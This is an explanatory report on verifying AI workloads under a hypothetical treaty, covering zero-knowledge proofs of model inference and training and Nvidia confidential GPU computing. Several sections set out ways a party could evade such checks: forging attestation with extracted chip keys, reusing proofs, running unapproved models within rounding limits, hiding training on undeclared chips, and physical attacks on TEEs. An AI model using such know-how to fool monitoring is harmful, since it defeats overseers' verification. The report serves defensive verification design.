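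*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, claims to remove this restriction. It keeps ordinary floating-point serving and proves that the rounding in each operation stays within set limits. In tests on five models, the limits rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of numbers. That is a good result on false alarms, but treaty verifiers also need to know how far a dishonest operator could steer a model's answers while staying inside the limits.

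Memory is the other large obstacle. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers, which take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The graphics card holds 96 gigabytes, so Solberg's prover handles one layer at a time and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It still ran out of memory on a text of 32,000 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six provers and also found that memory capacity limits what a machine can prove before data transfer speed becomes the main problem.

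Specialized hardware for proofs has mostly been designed without AI in mind. Of the twenty representative accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three came with a test on a machine-learning model or circuit, and all three tests used a type of network common in image recognition. Most designs speed up single operations, above all multi-scalar multiplication, the elliptic-curve operation that ZPrize also rewarded. Some AI provers still use elliptic curves and could benefit, but Sable does not use them. An accelerator's benefit also depends on how much of the total work it covers. If an operation takes 20% of the proving time, making it ten times faster cuts the total time by only 18%. Xia and colleagues found that the operation that takes the most time changes with the proof system and the length of the text, so a chip designed around a blockchain prover may speed up the wrong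 step.

### From zkLLM to Sable and FlashProve

Proofs of large language models are only a few years old. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which proved a pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) in 803 seconds. The table compares it with two systems from November 2026, using figures that Solberg compiled. The fifth column divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and gives the result in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

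| System | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Nvidia GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 | A100 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | H100 | Yes |

By this measure Sable is about 43 times faster than zkLLM. But Sable ran on a graphics card with 3.5 times as many cores, which also run at a higher speed. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of cores, better methods would account for a factor of about 12. Part of that factor comes from the fact that Sable leaves out zero knowledge.

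Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model on Solberg's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as running a faster 8-bit version in SGLang, a widely used serving program. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices and takes up 135 MiB. That size is hundreds of times Ethereum's limit of 300 KiB, but a single inspecting party could handle it, since checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

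FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, generates proofs for a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the table counts only those. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, and the overhead per GPU was about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. This overhead is close to Sable's factor of 90, although FlashProve also hides the weights. To keep them hidden, the prover has to repeat a 39-minute preparation step after about 16 million requests.

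Solberg explains that a default FlashProve proof checks a single token. It shows that the stated token is the committed model's first choice to follow a given text of up to 1,024 tokens, but not that the model wrote the rest of the reply. In the treaty example, an unapproved model could write almost the whole answer, and the proof of the last token could still be valid.

An optional setting checks every token of a reply. This adds little computation, because one pass through the model already produces a prediction at every position. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic measured no difference in speed. But this setting is less strict and accepts some tokens that the model did not rank first. A lightly retrained copy of the approved model might pass, since it would often produce tokens that the original also ranks highly.

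The looser standard exists because of the rounding problem. Anthropic took 192 replies that the model had generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer version's first choice at every position. Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that the two versions disagree on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position only about 0.1% of the time.

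Most AI services choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve also cannot confirm that the operator did so fairly. Solberg adds that a reply the operator has cut short passes as complete. Sable covers both by deriving the random choices from a number the customer supplies and proving that the reply ended where it should have. Solberg is describing a rival system, but Anthropic also lists FlashProve's restriction to non-random generation among its limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports the other limits from Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve works only for mixtures of experts, it reveals the model's architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

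Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol secure. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and that the team does not guarantee that they match. Nobody has formally verified the prover.

Other teams have reported results that are harder to compare. The company Attestable announced in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That is about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to the figures for Sable and FlashProve. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable did not name its proof system or publish a security analysis. DeepProve, from the blockchain company Lagrange, proves whole generated texts on ordinary processors, but Xia and colleagues list its speed as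 86 tokens a minute for a model with only 270 million parameters.

### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove than inference. A training step runs the model forward, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. A proof has to cover all of this, and a training run repeats it a great many times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a small image classifier.

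For language models, researchers have started with *low-rank adaptation*, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. VeriLoRA proves one such fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes on one GPU. Xia and colleagues estimate that this is about a thousand times as long as the step takes without a proof. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total over a single step, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because it handles the layers one after another. Training a model from scratch changes every weight, so proving a full step would presumably take even more work.

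Liang and colleagues prove a finished model's test score rather than how it was trained. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the finished weights, and the developer then proves the committed model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, though these times leave out some of the work of a complete proof.

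Parties to a treaty could use this method to confirm that an approved model passes an agreed test, since the developer can't adjust the weights after seeing the questions. But the developer does eventually see the questions, so the method doesn't suit tests that have to stay secret. It also can't enforce a ban on training, because a state that trains a forbidden model would never offer a proof about it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computation a training run used. Those proofs might help with an agreement that caps training runs, but only for runs that a developer declares.

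### What sampling makes affordable

If an operator proves only a sample of answers, the extra computing is the fraction proved times the proving overhead. The latest systems have low enough overheads that this fraction no longer has to be tiny. Proving 0.1% of answers adds 5% at an overhead of 50 and 9% at an overhead of 90, just under Cankaya's limit of 10%. To reach his ideal of 1%, an operator could prove one answer in 5,000 at an overhead of 50.

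Proving one answer in a thousand is enough to make large-scale cheating risky. An operator that used an unapproved model for 3,000 answers would escape detection about 5% of the time, provided that it committed to its records before the sample was chosen and that each proof covers the whole answer. Sampling looks much less practical for training, because proving even 0.1% of fine-tuning steps at an overhead of 1,000 times doubles the compute needed for the run.

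Sampling reduces only the machine time spent on proofs. The operator still has to generate every answer with the integer version of the model, because nobody knows in advance which answers the inspecting party will pick. In Solberg's test with 32 requests at a time, the integer version produced 213 tokens a second, against 366 for the ordinary 8-bit version. That workload would need about 70% more machine time, far more than the 5% for proofs. Much of the gap comes from software that hasn't been tuned yet. With one request at a time, the integer version was slightly faster than the 8-bit one.

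Valid proofs of every declared answer do not rule out undeclared work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 of them to serve its customers. It could prove every answer while the other 4,000 chips train a forbidden model. An inspector might estimate how many chips the declared answers should have needed, but that estimate depends heavily on the software, as the gap between 213 and 366 tokens a second shows. An operator with better software than it admits to would need fewer chips than the inspector estimates and could use the rest for undeclared work.

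A party inspected under a treaty could also pad its records by reusing proofs. Solberg notes that when Sable generates text without randomness, a server can store a proof and reuse it whenever the same request comes in again. This doesn't harm a customer, who gets the right answer either way, but an inspected party could invent repeated requests to make its chips appear busy. Proofs therefore need to be combined with monitoring of the building itself, using tools such as network taps and power meters. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND suggested another approach, in which chips answer challenges about the contents of their memory or prove that they have erased it.

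### Who paid for the latest systems

AI companies have begun to pay for this work, but it still draws on blockchain money and expertise. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which builds ZK rollups. Giacomo Fenzi, who worked on FlashProve, also co-wrote the list of open problems connected with the Ethereum Foundation's Proximity Prize. Apart from any code the two fields share, spending on Ethereum helped train specialists whom Anthropic later needed.

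Anthropic may also need fewer of those specialists than blockchain companies did. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude produced the system's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. If the claim holds up, the engineering will get cheaper, and checking it will make up more of the total cost.

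Blockchain companies have their own reasons to verify AI. Offchain Labs, which develops the rollup Arbitrum, expects AI models to make financial decisions on blockchains and wants a record that they ran correctly (*Verification of AI Model Inference*, 2026). But because proofs of large models can take hundreds of seconds per request, its researchers and their university co-authors propose checking samples of the computation instead of proving all of it (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). A customer that accepts this weaker guarantee has little reason to pay for the stronger one that rival states may want.

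It is too early to say that AI companies have replaced blockchains as the main funder. Ticong reports that FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its repository, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services. One project's budget can cover a prototype, but a product needs people to fix bugs and support new models for years. Universities, including several in China, are doing much of the remaining work. Xia and colleagues are at Shenzhen University, and some of the zkLLMPoT team are at Peking University. A Chinese inspecting party could therefore have its own experts examine a proof system before relying on it.

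No public accounts show how blockchain companies divided their spending, so nobody can calculate how much of their spending on proofs carries over to neural networks. The share is probably high for work on number systems, lookups, commitments and security analysis, which Sable reuses with modest changes. It is probably low for zkVM instruction sets and for accelerators that nobody has tried on AI. Blockchain spending did little for exact integer models or for weights that stay secret through millions of proofs, both of which the current systems need. Anthropic has now paid for a first version of each and released the code under an open licence. It has not paid for a full outside check, which would have to include reading the Lean statements by hand and auditing the prover line by line.

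## How cloud customers paid for confidential GPU computing

Confidential computing gives weaker evidence than a zero-knowledge proof but adds far less computing time. The fastest provers take roughly 70 to 90 times as long as ordinary inference, whereas a well-tuned confidential service on Nvidia's recent GPUs loses a few percent of its speed. Nvidia built the feature for companies that wanted to rent machines without trusting the people who run them.

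### One request, from startup to answer

Suppose a hospital rents a GPU to summarise patient records with a language model. It doesn't want the cloud company's staff or a hacker who has broken into its systems to read them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the intended sequence of steps for protecting the records. Much of what happens inside the GPU is undocumented, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from experiments on Nvidia's H100.

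1. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, starts a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The cloud company's software never holds the key. The processor also records a hash of the software it loads and can sign that record, with a signature that traces back to Intel or AMD.
2. The GPU starts up. Each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, so an intruder can't substitute altered firmware without Nvidia's signing key. The GPU then blocks the rest of the server from reading its protected memory.
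3. The GPU's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. The method, a Diffie-Hellman exchange, works even if someone records every message. Both sides derive temporary keys from the secret and use them to encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and configuration. Its signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia burned into that one chip during manufacture. Software in the virtual machine follows a chain of certificates from the signature up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has lost its validity, and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
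5. The hospital, or a key-release service that it trusts, checks the reports from both chips. If they are in order, it sends the key that decrypts the records. If the model belongs to another company, that company can hold back the key to the weights until it has made the same check.
6. The model runs. The virtual machine encrypts each request and places it in memory that the GPU can reach, and the GPU decrypts it inside its protected memory. Answers return the same way. When the hospital ends the session, a reset erases the keys and the GPU's memory.

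Nvidia signs the GPU's firmware, issues the chip's identity, decides which certificates are still valid and publishes the reference values that the GPU's measurements are checked against. A customer such as a hospital can accept this because it already has to trust whoever made its computers.

The check in the fifth step typically happens only once, at startup, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Confidence in later answers therefore depends on the software that passed that check. The GPU's report also covers only firmware and settings, not the AI model. In the imagined treaty, the two states would have to approve virtual machine software that only checks the hash of the weights against the approved one and serves the model.

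Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested parts of this design. They found that the H100 encrypted the content of commands between the driver and the GPU but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. Someone who controlled the server could follow the commands' status and might be able to reorder or repeat them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not determine whether the main path for customers' computations was secure, because the software that handles it is closed-source.

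### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia released confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, in early access in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024. At first it protected one GPU at a time, so a model had to fit into a single GPU's memory, which was 80 gigabytes on the H100s that Gu and colleagues used. A later mode put all eight GPUs in a server into one virtual machine but left the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic too.

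Nvidia's current generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production.

| Generation | Most GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
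|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1, later 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Rubin probably also changes who holds the signing keys. Its main processor, Vera, is Nvidia's own, and Nvidia credits Vera's confidential computing with making the rack-scale TEE possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Forging both chips' reports on a Hopper or Blackwell server would require secrets from two companies, but if Nvidia also signs Vera's reports, Nvidia's secrets alone would be enough on Rubin.

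### Why the measured slowdowns disagree

Early results showed a large slowdown. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran several language models in turn on one H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, which means the mode reduced throughput by 31–41%. Their test had to keep swapping models in and out of the GPU's memory, and confidential mode encrypts each model on its way in.

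Loading a model onto a Blackwell GPU is still slow in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured transfer speeds into a B200 of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, depending on the test, against about 52 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, a 70-gigabyte model would take 7 to 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. But a service that keeps one model loaded for weeks has this delay only once.

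Such a service loses time mainly on *launches*, the commands that tell the GPU to start each small piece of work. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because confidential mode sends the command through an encrypted channel. vLLM, a popular serving program, needed about 185 launches to produce the next token for eight users. At 12.25 extra microseconds per launch, that step should take 2.27 milliseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase of 2.28 milliseconds on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds in ordinary mode, so throughput fell by a third.

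Software can remove most of this slowdown by bundling the launches into one and copying finished tokens back to the processor in the background so the GPU doesn't wait. Another serving program, SGLang, lost 34–39% of its throughput on a single GPU without background copying. With background copying, the loss on a different model was close to zero in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

Using several GPUs adds a slowdown that software can reduce but not remove. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange partial results, and encryption cut the bandwidth between them by 11–18%. The delay mostly affects the stage when the model reads the prompt, so it makes up a smaller share of the total time when answers are long. On eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14% with 256-token answers and by about 3% in repeated runs with 2,048-token answers.

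Other Blackwell results fall between these extremes. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but language model serving lost 13–27% of its throughput. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance in its July 2026 benchmark. The results show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen settings reached 98%.

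| Measured by | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Swapping between models | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Serving | 13–27% |
| Nvidia | B300 | Serving, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Serving long answers, tuned software | About 3% |
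| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10–20% |

All the Blackwell figures come from companies that gain if customers adopt the feature. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala, which also sells confidential computing. Still, both teams published large performance losses as well as small ones, and both attributed the losses to traffic between the processor and the GPU rather than to the GPU's own computing. For verification, a loss of a few percent seems a fair working estimate for tuned software, but an operator who installs standard software may lose a third.

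A state with 10,000 chips would need about 310 more to make up for a 3% loss, which is well within Cankaya's 10% limit on the cost of a verification system. To make up for a 35% loss, it would need about 5,400 more.

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests on standard software, a GPU drew less power in confidential mode (543 watts) than in ordinary mode (687 watts) because it spent more time waiting. Inspectors who calibrate a power meter on machines in ordinary mode could therefore misjudge machines in confidential mode.

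### Who wanted it

Nertney and Mandakolathur name three privacy laws as sources of demand: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and, in the United States, HIPAA for health records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial firms. None of these laws mentions TEEs, but they make organisations responsible for protecting the data they hold, so a bank that moves records to a rented machine has to explain who could read them there. Confidential computing is one way to restrict that access. The bank could also keep the records in its own building, and having that option limits how much it will pay for confidential computing.

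Vendors describe the same buyers. Fortanix (2025), which sells security software for these GPUs, lists healthcare, finance and government. In Europe, Edgeless Systems offers an AI service on Nvidia's secure hardware to governments and regulated industries that care about *digital sovereignty*, meaning control over their own data and systems. A European ministry may worry that a foreign government will order a cloud company to hand over the ministry's files. Confidential computing helps protect against that, but the ministry still depends on American chip makers for the keys behind the attestation.

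Model owners want to protect their weights. Google lets customers run its Gemini models in their own buildings and, according to IT-Online, uses confidential computing on Blackwell chips to protect the models' code. Fortanix (2026) sells a similar service to other developers who want to send models to customers without risking theft. The risk grows when developers rent data centres abroad. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure site that holds a copy, and that local staff or governments may try to steal them. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now promotes a version of confidential computing called Confidential Bare Metal to frontier model developers that want to use data centres around the world.

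These developers are the commercial customers whose needs are closest to those of a treaty party, because a state might well spend heavily to steal a frontier model. Few states would spend as much to steal one hospital's records.

Large consumer firms are another source of demand. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and in 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google announced Private AI Compute. All three process AI requests on servers designed to prevent the company's own staff from reading the requests. Apple uses its own chips, so its spending adds little to demand for Nvidia's confidential computing feature. But Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to examine, and a phone sends its request only to servers that attest to running published software. Treaty partners would need something similar, because an inspecting party learns little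 from an attested hash if it can't examine the software behind it.

### What customers can rent

Google Cloud offers H100s in confidential virtual machines with Intel processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Tech Edition's list of eleven cloud companies that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing includes Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave and Lambda, but not Amazon, the largest cloud company.

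A company on such a list offers or plans to offer the feature, but the list doesn't show how many customers turn it on. Other software suggests that use on GPUs is at an early stage. When Red Hat declared its confidential containers (packaged applications that run in TEEs) ready for production on customers' own servers, it released support for Nvidia's GPUs only as a preview. In March 2026, the cloud company Corvex was among the first to announce a deployment of eight-GPU Blackwell servers with encrypted links, if the summary in BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* is right.

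Confidential mode slows the GPU, which raises the cost of each answer on top of any surcharge from the provider. At the same hourly rent, a 3% loss of throughput would make each answer cost 3.1% more, and a 35% loss would make it cost 54% more. Better serving software can therefore save a customer more than a large discount on the rent, by reducing the slowdown.

The main AI services have no documented option to run inference inside a TEE, so a hospital that wants this protection usually has to rent confidential GPUs, choose an open model and run the software itself, or hire a specialist to do so.

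### What came free with faster chips

Most buyers of Nvidia's chips get confidential computing whether they want it or not. When Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, it presented the feature as one of five innovations, along with faster links between chips and a new main processor. IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft praising the platform's scale, efficiency and performance. None of them mentions confidential computing. Nvidia presumably chose those quotations, so they are weak evidence of what the companies value, but they show what Nvidia expected to impress other buyers.

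Bundling makes the security hardware cheap for each customer. If designing the security features cost $300 million per generation and Nvidia sold five million chips (both numbers are invented), the cost would be $60 per chip, too little to affect a decision to buy a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars. This helps verification because data centres get the hardware without a regulator having to require it.

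But the same arrangement makes demand hard to measure. A company that never switches the feature on pays as much for it as a bank that depends on it, so Nvidia's chip sales don't show how much anyone wants confidential computing or which improvements they want. An outsider can't work out the transfer share from those sales either. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect the change to be as inevitable as the web's move from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS. That is a chip maker's forecast, but the comparison fits in one respect. HTTPS spread without visitors paying for it, after certificates became free and browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it.

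Customers pay more directly for software and services, such as Fortanix's tools, Edgeless Systems' AI service or a provider's help in setting up attestation. Much of the recent gain in speed came from this market. Asad and Grunseid built and tested fixes for standard serving software, and Nvidia has contributed similar changes to SGLang and to FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines. Those projects are open source, so a data centre under a treaty could use the improvements for free.

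### What this demand left unbuilt

In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described confidential computing as generally unsuitable for large-scale training and for the most powerful models, whose weights can take up several terabytes. The point about model size may already be out of date because of Rubin. A protected group of eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little for a two-terabyte model. Even if each Rubin GPU had no more memory than a B200, 72 of them would have about 13 terabytes. Nvidia promises performance comparable to unencrypted operation, but that is a vendor's claim, and the careful Blackwell studies show that performance depends heavily on software.

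Training across many servers is harder. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and each server's network card normally reads data straight from GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid explain that Blackwell blocks this shortcut in confidential mode. The data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across to the other server's processor and then to that server's GPU, through the same encrypted channel that makes loading slow. At 10 gigabytes a second, sending 10 gigabytes takes at least a second, while a 400-gigabit network link could carry it in a fifth of a second. Nobody has published how much this would slow a real training run, and the 10–20% in the table covers only eight GPUs in one server.

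A new standard called TDISP could remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card directly into its protected area. The processor, GPU and network card all have to support it, and in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid said it was not yet available on their equipment. Nvidia advertises network encryption at up to 800 gigabits a second for Rubin racks, according to Tech Edition, but that speed doesn't by itself show that a network card can read a protected GPU's memory.

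AI developers have a commercial reason to want faster confidential computing, since they may want to train in data centres they don't own. Other gaps have less to do with speed and arise because Nvidia designed confidential mode for cloud customers, who want to hide their work from everyone else. The mode disables the counters that record what a GPU is doing, because an attacker could use them to guess the workload, and it limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. The same counters could help an inspector tell inference from training. A treaty would work better with a mode in which the GPU reports a few agreed facts about its work and hides the rest, but cloud customers such as hospitals have no use for that mode.

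The hospital also chooses the software on its rented machine and checks the machine for its own benefit. Under a treaty, the inspected party would own the building and choose the software, and the inspecting party would see only the reports it received.

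## What commercial secure hardware does not protect against in a treaty

A *threat model* lists the attackers that a system has to withstand and those it may ignore. Confidential computing got its threat model from cloud computing, and a treaty would change most of it.

| | Cloud rental | Imagined treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine | A cloud company that the customer doesn't fully trust | The inspected state, or a company that it can command |
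| Who can open it | The cloud company's technicians | Anyone the inspected state sends |
| Who made the chip | A company that the customer has decided to trust | A company that may be based in one of the rival states |
| Who holds the keys | The chip holds its signing key and the maker certifies it | The same, unless the treaty changes it |
| Time and money for an attack | Limited by what the customer's data is worth | Years, a state's budget and spare machines to practise on |
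| What counts as failure | An outsider reads the customer's data | The inspecting party accepts a false report, or either side's secrets leak |

Cloud customers and operators have different interests, and each has some reason to keep the other honest. Under a treaty, however, the customer might be the inspected state's own AI developer, and the state could direct both the developer and the operator to deceive the inspecting party. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that a user can avoid trusting the cloud provider only if the provider doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer.

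The chip manufacturer's home country matters. Suppose an American and a Chinese data centre both use Nvidia chips. When China inspects the American one, it has to rely on a company under American law, and it may suspect that Washington could order Nvidia to help fake a report. When the United States inspects the Chinese one, it has less reason to fear that Nvidia would help China cheat, but China may worry that the chips contain hidden functions that pass its secrets to the United States. If each country used chips from its own companies, each would have to inspect the other using chips from a manufacturer that the other government might order to help it cheat.

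A rival also cannot check some of the maker's assurances, such as Nvidia's statement that it destroys every copy of an H100's private key except the one inside the chip. A bank can take that on trust, but a rival may not be willing to. An inspecting party could avoid relying on Nvidia's online checking service by using the company's option to check reports locally, but the local list of revoked certificates may then be out of date.

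### What the vendors exclude

The industry acknowledges these limits in its own documents. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes the main hardware and software vendors. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states the aim of ensuring that a machine's owner has no "economically or logically viable" way to get at the data inside a TEE. The paper adds that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. It excludes physical attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, attacks during chip manufacture or when the maker creates the keys, and attacks that only shut the machine down.

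The consortium says TEEs should resist simpler physical attacks, but the chip makers promise less. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a 2021 slide deck by Singh, recommends AMD's server TEE, SEV-SNP, for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", yet the only physical attacks it lists are "offline" ones, such as those on a machine that someone has just switched off. Nvidia's stated position is broader. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that its GPUs should withstand and exclude "sophisticated" ones. But on Hopper and Blackwell servers, a weakness in the Intel or AMD processor can undermine the GPU's protection.

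In 2025, academic teams in the United States and Europe showed that these exclusions matter in practice by using physical access to defeat current server TEEs from both Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because it relies on the processor's TEE. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes Ars Technica as saying that blockchains, nearly every cloud service, and AI, finance and defence companies rely on these products.

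The vendors replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel called the first findings "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption and said it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional mode on newer chips as extra protection against one of the attacks. When researchers extended the work to newer server chips in October, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) announced no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". AMD gave another team much the same answer.

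Relying on the operator for physical protection is defensible in the cloud, because a large provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with their machines. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Under a treaty, the party being inspected would control all of that physical protection.

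The exclusions go beyond physical attacks. AMD responded to *TDXRay*, a paper on side channels, which reveal secrets through the side effects of running a program, by placing every technique in the paper outside the SEV-SNP threat model. Vendors also exclude shutdowns, since no chip can stop its owner from turning it off. A shutdown is an inconvenience for a hospital, but under a treaty its cause matters. If 200 of 10,000 chips stop reporting one day, the inspecting party can't tell a cooling failure from a decision to use those chips for something else. The treaty would need a rule for how many missing reports count as a violation.

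### Why false reports matter more than leaked data

Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data, the code or the reports about them without detection. The hospital in the earlier example mainly wants confidentiality. In the treaty, the inspected party already has its own model and its customers' requests, so hiding them from the building's operator achieves little. The inspecting party mainly needs the reports to be true, though it also needs to hide its test questions from the operator.

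An attack that extracts a chip's signing key is worse for a treaty than one that reads a single set of records, because whoever has the key can sign a report with any content. They could report that a server was running the approved model when it was actually training a new one, and the signature would still be valid. ANSSI warns that extracted keys void every guarantee that remote attestation provides.

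How much a state can fake with one stolen key depends on what the inspecting party checks. If it checks only that a genuine chip signed the report, the state could use one key to fake reports for a whole building. If it keeps a register of all the chips and demands a separate report from each, the state needs a key for every server it wants to lie about. Intel suggests a similar approach, in which a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates.

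A register makes cheating take more work. With eight GPUs to a server, hiding training on 4,000 GPUs would mean extracting keys from 500 servers. If each server took a technician one day (an invented figure), ten technicians would need 50 working days. A state could manage that, but more people would know about it and inspectors would have more chances to notice. But a register would not help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the keys.

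Discovering a stolen key would also cast doubt on earlier reports. If inspectors found in December that someone had extracted a server's key, they might not know whether it happened in January or November, and would then have to treat a year of that server's reports as unreliable.

A genuine attestation report may also leave out some of the code running in the TEE. ANSSI found that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let customers check the whole sequence of software from startup to application. This gap should be easier to close than the weakness in keys. ANSSI says customers who run their own hardware can already close it, though this takes expert engineering, and two states designing a data centre's software together could do the same.

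### Whether confidential computing is enough to begin with

Harack accepts that confidential computing may not withstand attack by a great power but would still start with it. He argues partly that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program down to the last byte and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. Evaluators today can usually only put questions to a model, but confidential computing could also let them test its weights and training data without the developer handing over copies. The same system could show compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would spread its cost.

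Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. In July 2025, before the autumn's findings, they judged that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. One reason is that the same chip does the AI work and reports on it. Making the reports more secure may make the chip slower or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed. Another reason is that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

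The security record of commercial hardware is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. But they also note that iPhones, whose protections hobbyists used to bypass routinely, have become much harder to break, and they concede that existing chip features might be secure enough. *AViD Workshop 2026* is closer to their main view, concluding that attestations from a data centre under an adversary's control are probably insufficient on their own against a nation state, and that measurements from outside the chips would better resist some kinds of manipulation.

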